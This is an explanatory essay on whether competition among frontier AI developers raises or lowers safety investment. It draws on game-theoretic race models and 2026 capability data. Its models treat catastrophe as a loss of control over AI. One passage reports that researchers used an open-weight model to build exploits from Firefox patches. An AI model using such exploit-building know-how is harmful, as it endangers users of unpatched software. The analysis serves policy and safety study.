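# Does more competition among frontier AI developers lower or raise investment in safety?

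## What do "competition" and "safety investment" mean for frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies follow within months. These companies sell access to their models. Their safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time they spend on making the models less dangerous, plus the time they hold back finished models for testing. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether competition among the developers lowers or raises this investment.

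The argument that competition lowers safety investment rests on mathematical race models, in which developers compete to be first and can go faster by taking less care. These models typically predict a race to the bottom, in which rivals match each other's safety cuts. The opposite argument comes from theories of innovation, in which a firm that is level with a rival has a strong reason to improve its product. If buyers care about safety, the result can be a race to the top, in which rivals match each other's safety improvements. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Some people use "competition" to mean the number of companies, while others mean how close the runner-up is to the leader. "Safety" can mean a research team or a delayed launch.

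### Rivals, leads and prizes

The intensity of competition is how much a developer gains by getting ahead of its rivals and loses by falling behind. It depends on how many rivals there are, how large the lead is, and how much the winner gets. These factors can change in different directions.

Suppose two equally advanced firms are competing for a prize worth 100, which goes to the first to release a capable enough model. If both spend the same time on testing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one skips some tests, its chance rises to 80%, an expected gain of 30. Now suppose there are six firms and one is a year ahead. The leader has a 90% chance of winning and the other five have 2% each. Skipping the same tests would raise the leader's chance to 92%, an expected gain of 2, or a follower's to 3%, an expected gain of 1. There are three times as many firms, but the incentive to skip tests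 is less than a tenth as strong. The incentive also shrinks with the prize. If the prize falls from 100 to 10, a firm in the two-firm case gains only 3 by skipping tests.

It is unclear how much a developer gains by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists what an early firm can gain: secrets or patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and first access to scarce hardware, data and talent. It also acknowledges that followers can free-ride on the front-runner's research and wait until regulation is clearer, and that some scholars think such latecomer advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, speed is worth less and there is less pressure to cut safety investment. AI development may also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and the paper cites economic work on such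 races in which a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market favours a few large producers, because training a top model costs a great deal while serving one more customer costs little. They add that because the models are so general, their makers may end up competing for a share of nearly every market in the economy.

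### What counts as safety investment

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as testing a system during development, judging its likely effects before release, and being willing to delay the release or abandon the project. To see how competition affects these efforts, it helps to sort them by what a developer gives up to make them.

Safety research and staff need money and computing power, which a developer can pay for out of rising revenue without slowing anything down. Precautions reduce performance or sales, as with the speed limit on a self-driving car in the 2019 example. More recently, Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale with safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and goes only to organisations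 that pass a verification programme or to enterprise customers through a security product. Anthropic gives up some sales this way. Testing before release takes calendar time, the resource a rival can most directly turn to its own advantage.

Because safety efforts require different resources, one can rise while another falls. A developer whose revenue has doubled could hire twice as many safety researchers and still cut its testing period from ten weeks to three. Whether its safety investment rose or fell would then depend on whether it was measured by staff or by testing time.

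One kind of safety effort can also replace another. Research that automates a test may cut three weeks of work to three days without making the test less thorough, so a shorter testing period is by itself weak evidence of less care. Changes in precautions can be ambiguous too. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than its predecessor. That drop could come from research that made the filter more precise or from a looser filter.

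### Who bears the harm

A developer has a commercial reason to prevent some kinds of harm. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer may complain, leave or sue. Buyers who can judge a product's safety also pay less for a dangerous one.

Market pressure does not penalize developers in the same way for harm to people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the customers in the cars. A comparable AI case is a hospital whose network a stranger breaks into with a model's help. The hospital is not a customer, so it can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Liability law and regulation can make the developer pay for such harm, but only where they apply.

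Buyers of a complex model can rarely tell how safe it is, so they cannot demand a lower price for risks they do not see. Competition for customers therefore rewards developers for the safety that customers notice.

### Two firms and one choice

Suppose again that two evenly matched firms, A and B, compete for a prize of 100. Each chooses whether to test fully or cut testing. If only one cuts, it wins 80% of the time. A firm that cuts testing also causes expected damage of 40: 10 to itself through lawsuits and lost customers, 10 to its rival because the public comes to distrust the whole industry, and 20 to outsiders. The payoff table shows what each firm can expect to end up with.

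| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

If B tests fully, A gets 50 by testing and 70 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 10 by testing and 30 by cutting. Cutting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cut and get 30 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms would prefer that they both test fully and get 50 each, but neither can bring that about alone. Outsiders lose 40, which the table does not show.

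Two quantities drive the result. One is the safety tax, the speed or performance that a developer gives up in order to be safer. Here it is lost speed, and it costs a firm 30, the drop in its chance of winning multiplied by the prize. The other is the hazard externality, the part of the danger that falls on others and that the developer therefore leaves out of its own calculation. Here that is 30 of the 40. In symbols, a firm cuts testing when

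V × s > h

where V is the prize, s is the rise in its chance of winning, and h is the damage that comes back to the firm itself. With V = 100, s = 0.3 and h = 10, the left side is 30 and the firm cuts. Total damage does not enter. If outsiders stood to lose 2,000 instead of 20, both firms would choose exactly as before.

The formula also shows what would change their minds. If each firm had to pay for all the damage it causes, h would be 40 and both would test. If the prize were below about 33, both would test with no change in the law. The leader of the six-firm race, with s = 0.02, tests fully too. A quicker method of testing would lower s and have the same effect. Vipra and Korinek raise another possibility, that concentration may help producers take account of safety risks. In the table, a single owner of both firms would win the prize whatever it did, so cutting tests would bring it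 only damage. (They also warn that concentration blunts the market's discipline on quality.)

The table is a simplification in which the firms choose once, at the same time, and never interact again. Askell and colleagues argue that real companies can sometimes escape the trap, and four of the five conditions they name correspond to payoffs in the table. These are a large shared gain when both firms take care (the 50), a small loss for a firm that takes care when its rival does not (the 10), a small gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 70), and a large shared loss when both cut (the 30). The fifth condition is trust, which doesn't change the outcome while 70 exceeds 50, because a firm that trusts its rival to test still gains by cutting. If customers deserted any firm that cut corners while its rival did not, and the 70 fell to 45, each firm would do best to match its rival's choice,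 so the outcome would depend on what each expected the other to do.

### The frontier in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the longest consistent record for judging which of these situations the developers resemble. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table below shows each developer's best score from Epoch AI's list at two dates three years apart.

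| Developer | By end of August 2023 | By 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 121.1 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 126.2 | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | none | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | none | 156.4 |
| Google | 114.7 | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | none | 154.4 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 154.3 |
| xAI | none | 153.9 |

Frontier AI developers have more rivals than in 2023, and the rivals are closer together. In 2023 the fourth-ranked developer was almost 13 points behind the first. In 2026 the eighth was less than 9 points behind, or about seven months at the current rate of progress.

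No equivalent figures exist for late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because the index does not score models from before 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 took first place on the index on 14 March 2023 and held it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader, with Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the other notable producers at the frontier.

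Since then Epoch AI has counted 17 leading models up to June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover. Epoch counts models, so one OpenAI model overtaking another adds to the total. The count also has no threshold for significance, so a model can take the lead with a tiny gain in score.

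The lead changes less often when counted by company rather than by model. Going by the release dates in Epoch AI's list, first place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of the period. The ninth change is doubtful because Claude Fable 5 narrowly beats GPT-5.5 Pro in that list but narrowly loses to it in another edition of the scores. For a developer deciding whether to hold a model back, the median time a model stays in first place may matter more than the company count, because two extra months of testing is longer than that median.

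The autumn of 2026 fits this pattern. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, scored Anthropic's best model 58 on its index, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. According to TecAdmin's calendar, all three companies released new models between 9 and 18 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in the same period. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later at the same price.

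Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the same index and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. Google chose that comparison and did not compare Neon with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A week later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark but rated it poor at software engineering. Who leads depends a good deal on the task. In October, five companies, including Meta and Moonshot, each had the best score on at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index.

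Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, trail these companies' models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put their lag behind the best closed models at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, or 8 index points, for the first months of 2026. The lag was once far longer. On Epoch AI's scores, no open-weight model passed GPT-4 until Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

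The recent figures probably understate how far open models trail the leaders. Epoch AI itself cautions that developers of open models may tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and estimated that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to rely mostly on private or held-out material, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The top open-weight model's weights had not yet been released, and among models that people could download, the gap was 26 points.

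Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open-weight or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag between closed and open-weight models directly affects safety in cyber capabilities because it limits how long a leading developer's precautions can keep a dangerous capability from becoming widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that closed models have consistently led open-weight models on its cyber tests since 2023. It estimates the current gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, as The Decoder reported in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. By the end of that month, its researchers had used GLM-5.3,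 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each.

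## Why do race models predict less safety when there are more rivals?

The two-firm example above fixed the number of competitors. Adding more could change how much a firm gains by cutting its tests, or how much of the resulting damage it bears. Three race models predict, each for a different reason, that firms take less care when they have more rivals. Two of the three also include cases where more rivals lead to more care.

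### Carelessness costs less in a crowded field

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. (In the earlier formula, s was the rise in a firm's chance of winning.) The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels do not affect these probabilities.

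The size of µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. That closes the whole gap between the least and most capable teams if µ is 1, but only a quarter of it if µ is 4.

Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

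Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. Because every team is in the same position, all choose the same safety level s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find that s, let one team lower its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. The cost is that the team's own AI becomes more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε × 1/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

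s = µ / (en)

If the right-hand side is above 1, every team takes full precautions.

Adding rivals weakens each team's incentive to be careful, because a team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins the race. A team wins half the time in a field of two and one time in ten in a field of ten. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. All five would be better off if they all took full precautions, because each would then have a one-in-five chance of building a working AI instead of one in 25.

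An enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption for companies, because a company that comes second usually stays in business. With µ = 1 and e = 0.1, the formula gives full precautions for up to ten teams. How much worse losing is than winning therefore matters as much as the number of rivals.

The result also depends on the assumption that every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely, which makes the gain from cutting safety the same for any number of teams. A larger field contains more teams to overtake, but any one team is less often close to the top, and the two effects cancel. If capability instead follows an exponential distribution, in which a few teams are far better than the rest, the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as does the loss from cutting safety. The calculated safety level then does not change with the number of teams.

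### What the teams know about each other

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. A very capable team will probably win anyway and has little reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues find that a team with capability x chooses

s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

and takes full precautions once x reaches the denominator. With e = 0.5, that threshold is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. A team with capability 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four.

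If each team also knows every rival's capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up gets at most s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. Adding teams shrinks the average lead, so the leader chooses a lower safety level on average.

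Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e = 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

More teams mean more danger in most of the table. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is 4, where five teams are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks, and that a larger field is less likely to have a low-capability winner.

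At µ = 4 the explanation needs a small correction, because the threshold for full precautions also rises with the number of teams. The winner falls below its threshold 24% of the time with five teams and 14% of the time with two. When it does, the winner of a five-team race is usually just below, so its risk of disaster averages one in six, compared with one in three for the winner of a two-team race. Five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. At µ = 8 the risk of disaster with five teams is 0.12%, a tenth of the risk with two.

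Even in this exception, the typical team cuts its precautions when it faces more rivals. At µ = 4, the average safety level across all teams falls from 0.81 with two teams to 0.63 with five. The outcome is still safer because the most capable team wins, and it has the least need to cut precautions. A survey of developers' safety spending would therefore show a decline even though the risk had fallen.

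In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams don't know how they compare, and the researchers concluded that teams might be better off without this information. Published benchmark scores have since made such ignorance hard to maintain. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that public knowledge of teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead largely determines who wins.

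Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams in most situations, building trust between teams to lower e, and raising µ by favouring lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

### The same resources, spread over more firms

In that model, a team gains speed just by dropping precautions, and each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that resources are scarce. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

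They then compare industries that have the same total resources but different numbers of firms. With more firms, the industry moves resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the conditional risk of catastrophe, meaning the risk once some firm has reached AGI, is higher. Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. If two firms with 50 units each put 40% into speed, 60 units go to safety. If ten firms with 10 units each put 70% into speed, 30 units go to safety. Each firm devotes a larger share to speed because it is trying to outpace more rivals, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work.

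Beyond a critical number of firms, the race continues even though winning it has a negative expected value. Suppose, again for illustration, that the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With two firms, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and the winner can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. With six firms, the risk is 40%, and the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. All six would prefer that nobody reached AGI, which would leave them at zero. But a firm that drops out alone still faces the catastrophe its rivals might cause and can expect −80. It does better by staying, because a one-in-six chance of winning raises its expected value to −70.

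The size of the catastrophe makes no difference to this choice. If each firm stood to lose 2,000 instead of 200, staying in the race would still be better than dropping out, at −790 against −800. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using real-options mathematics, a way of valuing the choice to invest now or wait. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. This contradicts the reasoning behind nuclear deterrence, that the threat of a large enough shared disaster makes everyone hold back.

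The illustration assumes that one firm's exit doesn't change the risk. If the exit lowered the risk by one percentage point, a firm that stood to lose more than 1,000 would do better to leave. Whether one developer's restraint changes the total risk is therefore a central question, and it comes up again in the third model.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that their effect on conditional risk depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can spend more on safety as well as capability, but they raise it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk where there are few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

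The model could also explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation but keep investing. When every firm would like the race to slow, each benefits from a rule that binds them all. According to the Harris School's summary, a firm can also help itself by credibly committing to a slower, safer path, because its rivals should then slow down too.

### The price of a month's delay

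*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between frontier developers. Each developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. The more it puts into capability research, the sooner it completes the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Because the safety share is fixed, a developer invests more in safety by taking longer to complete this period.

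Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. But delay also adds risk, because running a dangerous model for longer gives it more time to cause a catastrophe. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. The total hazard is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over time. For example, a 1% chance each month for a year gives a total hazard of 12% and an 11% probability of catastrophe.

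A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out every lab's final stake. Otherwise, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Gan calls the strength of this effect the contest sensitivity, κ, and sets it at 0.075 per month. At that value, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning.

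The derivation considers one of N equally advanced labs that is deciding whether to arrive a month earlier. Gains and losses are expressed as fractions of that lab's own stake.

1. The lab adds danger. Gan assumes that each lab accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the cost to the lab is the value of a month divided by N.
2. It gets its money sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r.
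3. Its chance of the prize rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π and dividing by the lab's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the total final value of all the labs, Π/(Π + NB).

The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a race between level labs:

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

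Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes at least that much hazard. Under a common rule that limits every lab at once, the labs would slow down together. Some lab would win the prize at any pace, so discounting would be the only reason to go faster, and the hurdle would equal the discount rate, r.

Shared danger causes part of the gap between the two hurdles, called the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers N equal stakes but owns only one, so it counts only 1/N of the damage. This changes r to Nr, which adds (N − 1)r to the hurdle. The contest for the prize causes the rest of the gap, κ(N − 1)π.

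The externality in Gan's model covers only the damage to rivals, unlike the one in the two-firm example. Even his common rule, which maximises the labs' joint payoff, leaves out damage to the public. A government that cared about everyone would want the labs to go slower than that rule implies.

The table shows the hurdle, in hazard per month, for different numbers of labs, along with its consequences. Every hurdle includes 0.25% for discounting.

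| Case | Added by hazard externality | Added by contest | Hurdle | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.50% | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 0.50% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
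| Four racing labs | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

An extra lab gives each lab less reason to invest in safety, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival to win the prize from. The prize also becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value, which weakens the incentive to race, but not by enough to offset the effect of the extra rival.

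The contest sensitivity matters about as much as the number of labs. If the sensitivity were half as large, three labs would put 8% of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as large, three labs would race as hard as four do in the table.

### Contest or shared danger

The contest and the hazard externality together reduce safety, and it is not obvious how much each contributes. In the three-lab race, a lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, it will accept a month of delay only if that removes three times as much hazard, 8.3%.

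Gan removes each cause separately to see how much the difference in catastrophe probability, 75% against 6%, shrinks. Awarding the prize by lottery lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, so the contest appears to account for 91% of the difference. If Gan instead makes each lab count all the danger its own research adds, the hurdle falls to 2.75% and the probability to 33%. By this measure, the externality accounts for 61% of the difference and the contest for the other 39%.

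| Probability of catastrophe in the race | What Gan removes first | Share due to contest | Share due to hazard externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Contest | 91% | 9% |
| 75% | Hazard externality | 39% | 61% |
| 75% | Average of both orders | 65% | 35% |
| 25% | Contest | 69% | 31% |
| 25% | Hazard externality | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | Average of both orders | 44% | 56% |

At 25%, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. The common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, so the choice between racing and coordination matters less. The hazard externality is then the larger cause, on average over the two orders.

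The externality and the contest call for different policies. Liability that made a lab pay for damage to its rivals would address the externality but not the contest, which would weaken if the prize were smaller or if customers switched easily to a later model. Those changes would leave the externality in place.

### How much the numbers can bear

The 75% for three racing labs is an input that Gan took, along with the 18-month takeoff period, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that makes three labs settle on that share. The model's results are the changes from that starting point when a lab enters or leaves, or when a rule binds all the labs.

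The contest's role is large partly because of this method. Discounting and the hazard externality together account for 0.75% of the 8.3% hurdle, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If labs race less hard than he assumes, the contest is weaker than he estimates. Gan acknowledges this and describes the numbers as a scenario.

The calibration also fails at some plausible values. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is 5% to 10%. Below about 12%, no contest sensitivity makes labs settle on half their computing power, because discounting and the externality alone push them past half. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because each month is then so dangerous that arriving sooner greatly reduces exposure, which makes delay less valuable.

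Delay reduces danger in the model only because safety knowledge keeps growing while capabilities are held back. If extra time added nothing to safety knowledge, a month of delay would have negative value, and labs would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. Gan's figure of 69 months will not persuade someone who thinks that researchers can learn little about controlling advanced AI until they have it.

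The payoffs in Gan's model leave out customers, which produces odd results. Four racing labs spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, and serve no customers, though real developers need customers to pay for their chips. If a lab in the model could choose its safety share, it would move computing power from customers, who are worth nothing to it, to safety. Gan avoids this by holding safety at 5%. His model therefore shows how rivals affect speed, but not whether they cause a lab to shrink its safety team.

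The effect of extra labs can also reverse. Gan's main version assumes that the industry's hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of labs, so a new lab takes over part of the existing danger. In another version, each lab brings a fixed amount of danger. A new lab then no longer reduces the share of the danger each lab creates that the lab itself counts, but the prize still shrinks relative to the industry's total value. With the same inputs, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so beyond three, each extra lab makes the others slightly more patient. Total danger still rises up to five labs, the most Gan calculates, because more labs are creating it.

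The second version seems closer to reality, since a new developer that trains its own models creates new risks. If so, rivals beyond the third might leave each lab's care unchanged or even raise it a little, while making the world more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' exception, by contrast, teams were less careful but the outcome was safer. In both models, judging total risk by how much care each developer takes can give the wrong answer.

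### Safety quotas, restraint and open findings

Gan uses the model to test ways to slow the race, including requiring more safety work. If every lab had to spend 10% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. At 25% it would fall to 53.6%. The labs respond by racing harder, and at 25% they put all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, the 25% requirement would lower the probability to 4.1%.

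More productive safety research has a similar effect. If labs learned a quarter more from each month of safety work and kept their pace, the probability would fall to 63%. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan reports, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

He applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, but does not limit speed. In the model, audits that led to more or better safety work would reduce risk somewhat, but each lab would still have a reason to hurry.

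A second option is for one lab to slow down alone. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve, and the restrained lab becomes much less likely to win the prize. A lab that cuts its research only to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction that the same limit on every lab would.

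Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, when one lab shows a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. N is the number of labs, so the threshold is three times for three labs, which is exactly the value Gan assumes, and 48 times for eight. A small act of restraint is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up in a crowded field.

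The third option is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so it changes the whole industry's danger and arrival date in the same proportion. This removes the hazard externality too, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead a rival is, so the runner-up can judge whether cutting corners could win the race. Gan's labs receive the rival's results, so there is no lead left to win.

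Real publication falls well short of Gan's ideal. Open releases come after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start, and developers keep much of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it does not include deliberate misuse, such as the attacks on unpatched browsers that researchers have already built with an open-weight model. Immediate publication would make misuse easier.

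## Does a narrower lead make developers less careful?

Adding a rival usually shrinks the gap between the leader and the runner-up, so a model that varies the number of rivals also varies the lead. In a race between two companies, the number of rivals is fixed, so only the lead can change. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so its safety level falls to zero as its lead vanishes. That result comes from the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

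### How much a small lead matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that allows for luck. The racers are two states seeking a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, but the mathematics would be the same for two companies. Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs are the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and e again stands for enmity. A side's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety level.

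Side A's chance of beating side B is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × (kA − kB)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A side with a performance lead of 0.25 wins 68% of the time when m is 3 and 88% of the time when m is 8. If m is infinite it always wins, which is Armstrong and colleagues' case.

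Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for a method that works. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 draft of their paper, applies this to AI. Today's gap between leader and laggard should be more decisive if developers can reach the most advanced systems by adding computing power to known algorithms than if they still need an unknown algorithm. Gan's contest sensitivity plays the same role as m. At his value, a developer with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals wins only 55% of the time, which implies a fairly undecisive race.

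Suppose both sides know that they are exactly level. Their safety level follows from the same balance of gain and cost as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A small cut in safety, ε, now raises a side's chance of winning by mε/4, so the expected gain is ε × mse/4, against an expected cost of ε/2. The two are equal when

s = 2 / (me)

and both sides take full precautions if the right-hand side is above 1. Doubling the decisiveness therefore halves the care that level rivals take. The table applies the same reasoning to sides that are further apart, with e = 0.9.

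| Decisiveness (m) | Gap in capability | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 63% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 82% | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 50% | 72% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 77% | 51% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 87% | 9% |

A narrower lead makes the leader less careful in every row. The follower mostly takes less care as it falls further behind, but total risk still falls as the gap widens because the leader becomes both more careful and more likely to win. At a gap of 1, all the remaining risk comes from occasional wins by a careless follower.

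### When rivals can see the gap

The table assumes that both sides know the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues also work out the other two cases from Armstrong and colleagues' model, one in which each side knows only its own capability and one in which neither side knows even its own.

In a fully decisive race with e = 0.9, a side with capability 1 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.53, a compromise between the levels that would suit the different rivals it might face. If it learns that the rival's capability is also 1, both sides drop all precautions. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.1, it can take full precautions and still win. Disclosing a rival's capability can therefore make a race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on what that capability is.

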